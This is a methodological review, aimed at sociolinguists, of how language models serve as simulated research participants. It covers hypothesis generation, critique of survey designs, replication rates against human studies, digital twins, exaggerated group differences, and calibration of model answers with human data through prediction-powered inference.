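*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (Misra and Kim, 2024) used small models as stand-ins for children learning verbs. English speakers can say "She gave the ball to him" or "She gave him the ball", but some verbs sound right in only one of these patterns. A child who hears a new verb in one pattern has to work out whether it can also be used in the other.

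Misra and Kim trained five models on about four million words of speech addressed to children. Before looking for anything new, they checked that the models had learned basic grammar and could reproduce three known results from experiments with children. One of these results is that children extend a new verb more readily from the "gave him the ball" pattern to the "gave the ball to him" pattern than the other way round.

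They then taught the models an invented verb, "pilked", from one sentence at a time, changing only each model's representation of that word. After each lesson, they measured the probability the model assigned to "pilked" in the other pattern. Across 36,288 sentences, they varied the length of the two phrases after the verb and whether each phrase was a pronoun, referred to something living, was definite, or had already been mentioned.

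English speakers tend to put short, familiar things before long, new ones. Misra and Kim gave each sentence a point for each of eight features that fitted the usual pattern, then added or subtracted a term for length. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" has all eight features, and its two objects differ in length by three words, so it scores 8 + (1 + ln 3), or about 10.1. "Mark pilked a cup with water her" scores about −2.1.

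The higher the score, the more readily the models extended the verb to the other pattern. One explanation is that a learner who hears a verb in an awkward order, when the other pattern would have been more natural, concludes that the verb doesn't allow that pattern. The phrase directly after the verb had about three times as much influence as the next phrase.

Both results are predictions about children, and Misra and Kim sketch experiments to test them. In a revised version of the paper, which cites work from 2026, they still describe both predictions as untested.

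These predictions are more specific than most answers to a request for ideas, and they come from models that had already matched children in related experiments. But Misra and Kim took the scoring rule from linguistic theory, not from the models. They compared it with 127 alternatives and found that it fitted the models' behaviour best, so the simulation helped them choose between hypotheses that people had already framed.

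Misra and Kim say that studies designed to derive new hypotheses from models are rare in experimental linguistics. One encouraging precedent is an early neural network by Rumelhart and McClelland. Misra and Kim quote the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman's recollection that the network behaved in unexpected ways, and that people behaved the same way when researchers then tested them.

A sociolinguist could adapt the method by training a model on messages from one online community and then introducing an invented slang word in a single message. If the model then gave the word a high probability mainly in messages with certain greetings or spellings, the researcher could test whether readers use the same cues to guess who would say it.

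In *Systematic Framework of Application Methods for Large Language Models in Language Sciences*, Sun and Wang recommend prompting general-purpose models for exploration, hypothesis generation and pilots. For confirmatory work they recommend open models, often further trained on labelled examples, partly because providers update the general-purpose models, which makes results hard to reproduce. To study a model's inner workings, they recommend analysing its numerical representations of words.

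The advice on prompting is sound, but the divisions are oversimplified. Misra and Kim trained their own models to generate hypotheses, and even results from an open model can't confirm a claim about listeners.

### Looking for faults in a design

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the reasoning that a model writes before each simulated participant's answer than on the answer itself. The system creates fifty simulated people, each with a short biography, and gives them a draft study one question at a time. Another model searches the reasoning for signs that the simulated participants have interpreted a question differently, and the researcher decides which criticisms to act on.

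One survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. A simulated participant who knew a lot about AI answered "often", on the grounds that someone with that knowledge would be good at spotting it. Another, who knew little about AI, answered "not sure". The question didn't distinguish between seeing such content and recognising it. Hazra and colleagues argue that simulated participants needn't be realistic to help find such problems, because an ambiguous question is faulty no matter who reveals the ambiguity. A speaker evaluation could have the same problem if some raters take "careful" to describe the typing and others the person.

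Hazra and colleagues compared their system with a human pilot and with Claude Opus 4.6, which read the design without any simulation. The test used one survey of 112 questions, counting each row of a grid separately. For the human pilot, six people were each paid $25 to take the survey and criticise its questions. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The averages were 2.44 for the system, 2.31 for Claude and 1.53 for the human pilot.

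This is a narrow test of a human pilot because it counts only written criticisms, and some of the six offered none. Pilot participants' answers are often more useful than their comments. The answers can show that everyone chooses the same point on a scale, or that people give up halfway through.

The simulation's contribution is also unclear. The system found 49 moderate or serious faults that Claude missed, and Claude found 11 that the system missed, but the system's average was not significantly higher than Claude's. On the 14 questions that all three criticised, the system's criticisms were significantly better. However, the part of the system that wrote the criticisms used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could explain some of the difference. A researcher with little time might get much of the benefit by asking a good model to criticise the questionnaire directly.

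Twelve researchers also tried the system on their own studies. In a survey of women in Ethiopia, it found a question that asked people who had no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The team had already discovered this fault in the field. The system rated 46 per cent of the faults it found in existing questions as highly serious, but the researchers gave that rating to only 21 per cent.

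Researchers working in India and Ethiopia doubted that the simulated people were realistic. One thought the simulated Indian participants resembled a stereotype from the 1980s, but found the criticisms accurate. Hazra and colleagues did not test whether the revised studies produced better data, though that would be the most important evidence for using the system.

### From "funnnn" to a testable prediction

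There may be no published sociolinguistic study that has gone all the way from a model's suggestion to a test on people.

The nearest case comes from research on consumer behaviour. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined language models, other machine learning and psychology experiments to find hypotheses in more than 60,000 headlines. They then tested some of these on new data about how people responded to headlines and social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement. Mentioning videos or other multimedia increased it in one setting and reduced it in the other. A sociolinguist should therefore test a hypothesis in more than one kind of text.

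A sociolinguist might want to know what letter lengthening, as in "funnnn", suggests besides informality, carelessness and youth. They could give a language model those three meanings and ask for others, with a reason for each. The model might list sarcasm, flirting and warmth, and give as its reason for warmth that the spelling imitates an affectionate, drawn-out way of speaking.

A useful hypothesis explains why lengthening can seem warm. The claim that it can is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. If lengthening seems warm partly because it imitates speech, a writer should seem warmer with "greaaaat" than with "greatttt", since speakers can draw out a vowel but not a "t". Both spellings add three letters to the same word, so the researcher can compare them in otherwise identical messages.

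Each participant could rate the writers of twenty messages for warmth from 0 to 100, with ten messages for each kind of lengthening. The researcher would vary which messages get which spelling between participants. Suppose the difference between a participant's two averages has a standard deviation (σ) of 20 points, and the researcher decides in advance that an average difference below 4 points is too small to matter. Detecting an average difference of δ in a single group takes about 8σ²/δ² people, or 8 × 400/16 = 200 here.

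The prediction fails if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval is below 4 points. With 200 people, the interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, so if the true difference between the spellings is zero, the study has about an 80 per cent chance of showing that the prediction is wrong.

Before settling on a warmth scale, the researcher should show some lengthened words to about fifty other people and ask what comes to mind, without mentioning the model's suggestions. If one reader in twenty would mention a particular meaning, the chance that at least one of the fifty does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Their answers could add:

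- Meanings that the model left out.
- A rough idea of how common each meaning is. If nobody mentions anything like warmth, another suggestion may be a better use of 200 participants.
- Disagreements between readers. Some may find "funnnn" affectionate and others irritating, perhaps depending on their age or whether they write that way themselves.
- The situations that matter to them, since lengthening may seem friendly from a cousin and odd from a bank.
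- Readers' own words for the scale, which might be "excited" or "friendly" instead of "warm".
- Signs that some people think the writer held down a key by accident.

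## Simulated and real participants compared across the social sciences

Psychologists, political scientists and market researchers have repeated hundreds of experiments and surveys with simulated participants. Sociolinguists have only a few direct comparisons, so this larger body of work is the best available guide to how often a simulated study gives the same result as a human one. Most of it concerns opinions and decisions, but many of the experiments resemble speaker evaluation in that researchers give people slightly different texts and compare their answers.

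### Effects that people did not show

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In each original experiment, people read about an imagined situation and said how they would respond. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li thought such experiments might suit a model because human participants don't need personal experience of the situation either.

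Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects (the average effects of changing one thing) but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. Campbell-Kibler was looking for an interaction when she asked whether "-in" affects Southern listeners differently from others. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which simulated participants in media research, found a wider gap, reproducing 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people because they need larger samples, so the models aren't the only reason for the gap.

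When the original experiments had found no significant effect, Cui's models produced one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases. A model that produces significant effects this often is not much use for screening out bad hypotheses.

The narrow spread of model answers probably explains part of this. Suppose two versions of a message each get 100 ratings, and the averages differ by 1.5 points out of 100. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 18, as people's typically did in the spelling experiment, the standard error of the difference is 18 × √(2/100), or 2.5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 4, the standard error is 0.57 and the same difference is significant. With enough runs, almost any change of wording will have a significant effect on a model's answers. Cui and colleagues suggest that their models' data may be less noisy, and some of the original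 studies may have missed real effects, but a tiny effect in a model's answers is not evidence of the same effect in people.

The models' effects were also two to three times as large as people's on the scale that Cui and colleagues used. A human effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.20 would rise to between 0.38 and 0.54 in a simulation. According to Tsinghua University, Li again attributes this to repeated calls to one model varying too little within each group. As with GPT-5's carefulness ratings, a narrow spread makes standardised effects look larger. A sociolinguist should therefore decide in advance how many points of difference would matter, and ignore the simulation's significance tests.

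Cui's team adapted the materials when a model misunderstood something or kept giving identical answers. This is sensible in a pilot, but it means the replication rates measure what models can do with some help.

Models have become better at reproducing the results of studies with human participants. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of eight studies. In six others, its answers were too uniform to analyse.

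Replication rates in Cui's study were much lower for topics such as race and gender, which Li attributes to developers' safeguards that lead models to choose ethically safe answers. Research on language attitudes often concerns these topics. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave positive descriptions when a prompt named a race and negative ones when it used a dialect without naming a race, so the safeguards may interfere less in a matched-guise experiment than in a survey.

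### Predicting the effects of a message

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is better evidence for simulation. It uses 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative samples, totalling 119,330 participants in the United States. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who had seen one version of the materials or another, then used the difference between its average answers for each version to predict the real effect.

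The 469 predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives the correlation in an earlier version of the study as 0.85. These are correlations between differences, so GPT-4 could not have reached 0.85 just by knowing which questions most people agree with. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in effects once the researchers had adjusted for measurement error, which is equivalent to a correlation of √0.91, or 0.95. By the rough calculation for the spelling experiment, GPT-5 reached only about 59 per cent of the highest possible correlation.

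It may be easier to predict effects across seventy experiments on different topics than across seventy spellings that all lower formality. A model can do well on the first task by predicting small effects for kinds of message that hardly ever work. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, large projects that usually compare many treatments with the same aim. The correlations were lower for these 606 effects than for the main archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A comparison of many variants on one scale looks more like a megastudy than like the main archive.

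The type of experiment matters too. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review both projects in *This human study did not involve human subjects* and put the correlation between human and model effect sizes at roughly 0.5 for the experiments that Cui's team repeated.

GPT-4's predicted effects in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real ones, according to an account by Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. Halving the predictions would work only if the error were always a factor of two. In the spelling experiment, GPT-5 exaggerated the average drop in carefulness (62 points predicted, 42 observed) and slightly understated the drop in formality (38 predicted, 44 observed). A researcher would need human ratings on each scale to know which correction to make.

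Averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than using either alone. Sociolinguists could easily do the same. Before a study of "funnnn" and "greaaaat", five colleagues could write down the differences they expect, and the researcher could combine these with a model's predictions to choose which words to test.

### Memorised results

A model may reproduce a paper's findings because the paper was in its training data. A high replication rate for published studies would then be weak evidence of how well the model predicts the results of new studies.

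Many of the studies in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high for these. GPT-4 can't have memorised results that weren't public, so memorisation is not the main explanation for its success on these studies. Schröder and colleagues argue that models can't simulate human psychology in novel scenarios that go too far beyond their training data. The finding counts against a strong reading of that claim, because some new experiments are evidently close enough to the training data for GPT-4 to simulate.

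An unpublished experiment can still resemble published ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are models given detailed information about a particular person so that they can answer as that person would. In a classic experiment on the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option is already selected, the twins showed a strong effect, but they did not reproduce it in a new design. Their answers in the classic version may have been based on its similarity to experiments in the literature and the results reported there.

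Opinion polls show something similar. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. (Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer.)

A pre-test can reasonably generalise from earlier research, as human experts do, but it will be less reliable for more original hypotheses. Textbooks describe the social meaning of g-dropping, so a model's success with "workin" is weak evidence that it can predict the social meaning of a spelling that became popular last month.

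The spelling experiment will also become less useful as a test because the paper is now online, and a newer model that agrees with people more closely may have been trained on some of the results. A researcher could check for this by collecting human ratings for seventy new pairs and comparing the model's agreement with people on the old and new sets. This would detect only a large effect of memorisation. With seventy pairs in each set, a correlation of 0.52 on the old pairs would have to fall to about 0.23 on the new ones for the difference to be significant.

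### Twelve classic studies and some political headlines

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark built from twelve well-known studies. The paper tests ten models on 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported. One hypothesis is that students think their peers are more comfortable with drinking on campus than they are themselves. The models' agreement with people was limited, even though their training data almost certainly included descriptions of many of these studies.

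The benchmark's first score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For a simple test of whether an effect exists, it is

PAS = π*ₕ*π*ₐ* + (1 − π*ₕ*)(1 − π*ₐ*),

where π*ₕ* is the probability of an effect given the human data and π*ₐ* is the probability given the simulated data. If both are 0.95, the score is about 0.91. If the simulated data are completely uninformative, π*ₐ* is 0.5 and so is the score. Tests that also consider the direction of an effect use three probabilities instead of two. Averaged over the twelve studies, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.59.

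The second score measures how closely the simulated effects match the human ones in size, and equals 1 only if they match exactly. If every simulated effect were twice the human one, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but this score would be about 0.51 for human effects with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest score for any model was 0.29, and most were below 0.2.

Liu and colleagues ran each model with four kinds of prompt, from no description of a participant to a full backstory. More detail did not reliably help. With backstories, Gemini 3 Flash's score for conclusions rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual thinking, but fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on studies of strategic games. Each area has only four studies, so a single study can change the score considerably. Many of the ten models were small or inexpensive versions, and larger ones may do better.

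*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) included a more capable model, GPT-5.2, in an experiment on political news. In the experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. For every human rating, the researchers described the participant to a model, showed it the same headline and any label, and asked for a rating.

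| Result | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for headlines from one's own political side (points) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Share of variance explained by the label | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Share explained by political groups reacting differently to the label | 0.002 | negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |
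| Correlation with people's changes in rating | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on every measure, including a difference that depends on who the participant is. This is the best evidence in these studies that newer models might simulate group differences well. Gemma's correlation was almost as high, but its simulated participants preferred headlines from their own side only about a third as strongly as people did. The effect of the label also depended more on political affiliation in Gemma's simulation than it did among people. A researcher who checked only the correlation would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.2.

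### Groups in simulated surveys

If a model's predictions are off by the same amount for both versions of a message, the error cancels out of the predicted difference in people's answers. The error remains when the model is used to predict the answers themselves, as in a survey.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly (Smith et al., 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The study used digital twins, and errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report).

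The *Nature* study, by contrast, found slightly better predictions of messages' effects for white and Republican samples. This is compatible with the other result, on Republicans' opinions, because a model can misjudge a group's opinions and still correctly predict what changes its answers.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

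The models' answers for specific groups were also less accurate than using the survey's average for every group. This can happen even when a model gets the direction of a difference right. Suppose 60 per cent of graduates and 50 per cent of other people agree with a statement, and the groups are equally large. Predicting the overall average of 55 per cent for both groups is wrong by 5 points for each. A model that predicts 70 per cent for graduates and 45 per cent for other people gets the direction right, but its average error is 7.5 points.

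The models' accuracy probably also depends on language and country. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models usually predicted opinions best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries.

Repeating a simulated survey doesn't reveal these errors. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog of the research network CRC TRR 190, describes a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 simulated ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, covering 123 variables. The simulated samples could come to match one another very closely without matching the human samples equally well.

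### Digital twins

Supporters of digital twins hope that detailed information about real people will restore the variety that simulated samples lack. Peng and colleagues built digital twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including questions about personality and economic preferences. Both the people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The next table compares the full twins with simpler methods. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the correlation measures how well each method predicts which people will give higher answers.

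| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is only 12 points above the 63 per cent that random answers reach. The hundreds of extra answers improved the ranking of people but hardly brought the predictions closer to what each person said. This is possible because the twins' predictions can be too high for everyone and still put people in the right order.

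On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of versions given only the demographic facts than to those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence of stereotyping. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

An earlier project looked much more successful. It built 1,052 simulations from interviews, and these predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the same people's answers two weeks later did. Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated theirs across people for each question. Almost everyone agrees more with some statements than with others, so a model can get a high correlation across questions by predicting the average answer to each one. A sociolinguist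 who wants to know which listeners dislike "-in" needs correlations across people.

Even for estimating averages, the twins did only about as well as eight randomly chosen people would. Their average answer differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations. The average of *n* randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, which matches the twins' squared error when *n* ≈ 8 (1/0.352²).

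Peng and colleagues also tried the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with the temperature at 0 gave the highest correlation, 0.232. More capable models have appeared since, and GPT-5.2's results on the headlines are a reason to keep testing. But a model can get better at mathematics or coding without getting better at imitating an ordinary person. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, which made them less like the participants.

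Correlations were lower where some answers were more socially acceptable than others. This weakness is especially relevant to language attitudes because people may also hide unpopular opinions about a language, which is one reason researchers use a matched guise.

### Differences between groups and within them

If a company wants to know which of two slogans is more popular, it may not matter that a simulation exaggerates the differences between young and old people, as long as it picks the right slogan overall. But sociolinguists often study the differences themselves, asking whether younger listeners hear a variant differently and how much people of the same age disagree.

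A simulation can exaggerate the first kind of difference while hiding the second. In this invented example, two groups of listeners of equal size rate how friendly a speaker sounds, from 0 to 100.

| | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average in group A | 55 | 60 |
| Average in group B | 45 | 40 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 18 | 6 |
| Share of all variation that lies between the groups | 7% | 74% |

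Total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. For people, this is 18² + 5², or 349, of which only 25 is between groups. For simulated participants, it is 6² + 10², or 136, of which 100 is between groups. The simulated ratings vary less overall, but group membership seems to explain most of their variation.

If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random listener from group B would give a higher rating than one from group A about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent in the simulation. A sociolinguist relying on the simulation would conclude that the variant means one thing in group A and another in group B, although the groups overlap heavily. The disagreement among Campbell-Kibler's listeners over whether Elizabeth sounded compassionate or condescending would probably disappear in the simulation too.

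Wang and colleagues' objection to flattened groups applies here, but sociolinguists have a further problem because they also study popular beliefs about how different groups speak and listen. If a model is told to answer as a 70-year-old and rates "funnnn" as irritating, it may be repeating the common belief that older people dislike such spellings. That belief is worth investigating, but the rating doesn't measure how older readers react. A similar belief may explain why the model's answers as Straattaal users were far more favourable than those of real users.

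A researcher can apply Ratto's comparison before trusting any simulated group, using some human ratings from each group, split into two halves. The researcher uses the first half to calculate an overall average for each text, and the second to check whether the model's prediction for a group is closer to that group's ratings than the overall average is. If it isn't, telling the model who the listeners are has made its predictions worse, and the researcher would do better to leave the group out of the prompt.

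## Designs that combine model data with human data

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for combining model answers with human ones. In validate-then-simulate, researchers show that a model agrees with people in some cases, then rely on the model alone in others. In simulate-then-validate, they use the model to choose what to test, then test it on people. In statistical calibration, they collect many model answers and fewer human ones, and use the human answers to correct the model's error.

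Only calibration can support a confirmatory claim that rests partly on model data. Simulate-then-validate can also lead to a well-tested claim, but all the evidence for it comes from the human study. Validate-then-simulate provides neither human data on the new cases nor a statistical guarantee to make up for the lack of it.

### Relying on agreement in earlier cases

After GPT models reproduced some of people's behaviour in trust games, one group of researchers argued that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. An inference like this is safe only if two conditions hold, which Hullman and colleagues take from econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues.

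One condition for these designs is that the model's training text contains none of the cases, old or new, because memorised results could inflate the agreement between model and human data. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so a careful researcher has to use a model with public training data or material written after training ended.

The other condition, that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing, is harder to meet. Suppose people find a speaker equally friendly with "-ing" and "-in", at 50 points out of 100. If a model gives the two versions 52 and 48, each rating is only 2 points off and the errors average zero, but the model shows a 4-point effect that is absent from people's ratings. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly. An analysis based on those labels was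 still off by roughly 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

Researchers need human answers to the new cases to check this second condition, and if they had enough of those, they wouldn't need the model's answers.

Random sampling partly solves this problem. A researcher could list 500 respellings, draw 70 at random and have people rate those. The model's accuracy on the 70 is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 500, even if it has memorised some of them. This wouldn't work with the 70 pairs in the spelling experiment, because Nguyen and Rosseel selected them by hand. High accuracy still doesn't rule out errors that differ between variants. But human ratings for a random sample are also what calibration requires, so the researcher can use them to correct the model.

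### Screening candidates with a model

Simulate-then-validate avoids both conditions because its conclusions rest on human data. Whether it saves any work depends on how well the model distinguishes real effects from false ones.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 candidate social meanings for a set of variants are real. A model flags 80 per cent of the real ones and 40 per cent of the others. The last row of the table uses rates of 81 and 83 per cent instead.

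| | Real | Not real | Total | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Flagged by the model | 16 | 32 | 48 | 33% |
| Set aside | 4 | 48 | 52 | 8% |
| Flagged at rates of 81% and 83% | 16.2 | 66.4 | 82.6 | 19.6% |

With the first pair of rates, the researcher runs 48 human tests instead of 100 and screens out four real meanings. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the 48 tests should confirm about 13 real meanings and 2 false ones. Testing all 100 would confirm 16 real and 4 false. Screening is therefore worthwhile here for a lab with a limited budget.

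The screen helps because it flags real meanings at twice the rate of the others. The odds that a flagged candidate is real are the original odds times the ratio of the two rates, or (20/80) × (0.8/0.4) = 1 to 2. With rates of 81 per cent for real meanings and 83 per cent for the others, the ratio is slightly below 1. The flagged set then has no higher a share of real meanings than the original list, and dropping 17 candidates at random would have worked as well.

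Those last two rates are the highest that Cui and colleagues found in their replications, and they may come from different models. A non-significant human result also doesn't prove that an effect is absent, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower. Nobody has measured either rate for sociolinguistic hypotheses.

Ranking candidates by the size of the predicted difference can probably improve the screen. Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarser than they look, so the fifth candidate may be no better than the fifteenth. They suggest that labs report how they used models in discovery alongside the final human results, which would eventually show how coarse the rankings are.

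The same method could help researchers choose which published findings to replicate. They would rerun many old speaker evaluation studies on a model, then repeat with people the ones whose results looked fragile. This is unlikely to work for famous findings that the model has memorised.

### Correcting the model with human answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know how friendly people find the writers of 2,000 messages that all contain an unconventional spelling. A model rates every message, with an average of 57 out of 100. The researcher then draws 100 of the messages at random and has a different person rate each one. The human average for these is 40, while the model's average for the same 100 is 55. The model is therefore about 15 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

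model average on the large set + (human average − model average on the shared set) = 57 + (40 − 55) = 42.

The estimate is 42 rather than 40 because the model rated the sampled messages 2 points lower than the whole collection. That suggests the sample happened to contain slightly less friendly messages, and the formula adjusts for it. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If all its ratings were 20 points higher, the estimate would still be 42.

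If the model's ratings are mostly noise, though, the 2-point adjustment is noise too. A weighted version deals with this by using only part of it:

estimate = human average + *λ* × (model average on the large set − model average on the shared set) = 40 + 2*λ*.

This gives 42 again when the weight *λ* is 1, and 40 when *λ* is 0, which leaves out the model's data. The researcher chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. That weight is higher when the model's answers track people's more closely. This weighting is part of a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023 to combine a few trustworthy measurements with many predictions.

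The weight matters most when the model predicts human answers poorly. With unlimited model data, the unweighted correction improves on the human average only if the correlation between human and model answers exceeds half the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one. If people and the model vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5. Below that, the human average alone is more precise. A well-chosen weight largely prevents this loss of precision.

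Researchers can also estimate the model's error separately for each type of text. In the spelling experiment, GPT-5 predicted that digits would lower carefulness ratings by 62 points, but people's ratings dropped by 34. A researcher could therefore subtract 28 points from the predicted drop for a new digit spelling such as "w8", but only 22 from the predicted drop for a typo with swapped letters. This method requires enough human ratings of each type of text to estimate its error.

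*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to experiments with both people and models. Human answers remain the gold standard, and the model's answers are treated as "potentially informative observations". The paper's power analysis helps researchers decide how to split a budget between the two.

Speaker evaluation studies mostly concern contrasts, so the corrected quantity should usually be a difference score. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes free software for comparing two conditions this way. Some of its methods have the model predict each person's answer under both conditions. This helps when the two predictions rise and fall together, for the same reason that pairing reduces error in difference scores. The software chooses the weight using one half of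 the human data and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves, so that the choice of weight doesn't bias the result.

Their demonstration uses invented data with a true effect of 0.3. The 200 human answers alone gave an estimate of 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.76. Adding the model's predictions gave 0.18, with a narrower interval of −0.01 to 0.37. Both intervals contain the true value, but only the first excludes zero. Calibration is right on average over many studies, but any single corrected estimate can still be far from the true value.

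### What the correction assumes

The shared set and the large set must represent the same population of texts and the same population of raters. If the researcher has people rate the 100 most interesting messages instead of a random 100, the correction describes the model's error on interesting messages. If the raters are students, the corrected estimate describes students, even if the prompts mention pensioners. Statisticians have developed versions of the correction that reweight an unrepresentative sample, but these require a good description of how the sample differs from the target population.

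The human answers used to correct the model must also be absent from its training data, since otherwise its errors on them would look too small. This requirement is weaker than the ban on any overlap with the training text, because the training data can include the messages themselves.

Finally, the study needs enough human answers to estimate the error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that its planning formulas become noticeably less reliable with fewer than 20 human answers. The formulas also assume that answers are independent, which they aren't when each participant in a speaker evaluation rates many texts. The paper leaves such designs to future work, so a sociolinguist would have to adapt the method or give each participant a single text. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) addresses the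 related problem of estimating many quantities at once, as in a comparison of seventy spellings with a few ratings each.

### How many people the model is worth

The benefit of calibration is a larger effective sample size, meaning the number of human answers that would give an equally precise estimate without the model. With *n* human answers, *N* further model answers and a correlation of *r* between the two, it is

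*n* / (1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)).

As the number of model answers, *N*, grows, the effective size of the human sample approaches *n*/(1 − *r*²). This is 1.04 times its actual size, *n*, if *r* is 0.2, 1.33 times if *r* is 0.5 and 1.96 times if *r* is 0.7. Model answers beyond the first few thousand barely increase the effective size.

So far the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula, this implies an *r* of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also cite a project that added predictions to 100 human answers from large social surveys, with gains of up to 14 per cent. They attribute the modest results partly to the models and statistical methods, which may improve, and partly to the fact that people often answer the same question differently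 on different days, which no model can predict.

The software's planning example gives a much more optimistic result. For a budget of $5,000, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction, it recommends recruiting 970 people and generating predictions for 7,500 simulated ones, which is as precise as using about 1,900 people alone. But the predictions in that example were made by adding some noise to the answers they were meant to predict, and correlate with those answers at about 0.64 and 0.77. A researcher should measure the real correlation in a pilot before committing to a budget.

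The *r* in the formula is the correlation with individual answers. A correlation with averages is usually much higher, because averaging removes the differences between people. For difference scores in the spelling experiment, GPT-5's correlation with people's averages was 0.524, which would suggest a gain of 38 per cent if it were used in the formula. Based on the rough reliability estimates behind the noise ceiling for formality, its correlation with one person's difference score would be only about 0.25, and the gain about 7 per cent. Nguyen and Rosseel could have achieved the same gain by recruiting 15 more participants, for about £20.

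The correlation between averages is the right one to use only when the researcher wants to generalise to a large collection of texts and has human averages for a random sample of them. The texts are then the units of analysis, and a correlation of 0.524 would make 70 texts worth about 96. This gain in texts can be worth having, but it doesn't mean that the model has replaced any listeners.

By contrast, *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) treats cheap extra answers from a model as an advantage in themselves, because a larger sample has more statistical power. Its theorem is correct for a fixed true difference, but the difference in a model's answers may not match the difference in people's, so the extra power may only help to detect an effect that people don't show.

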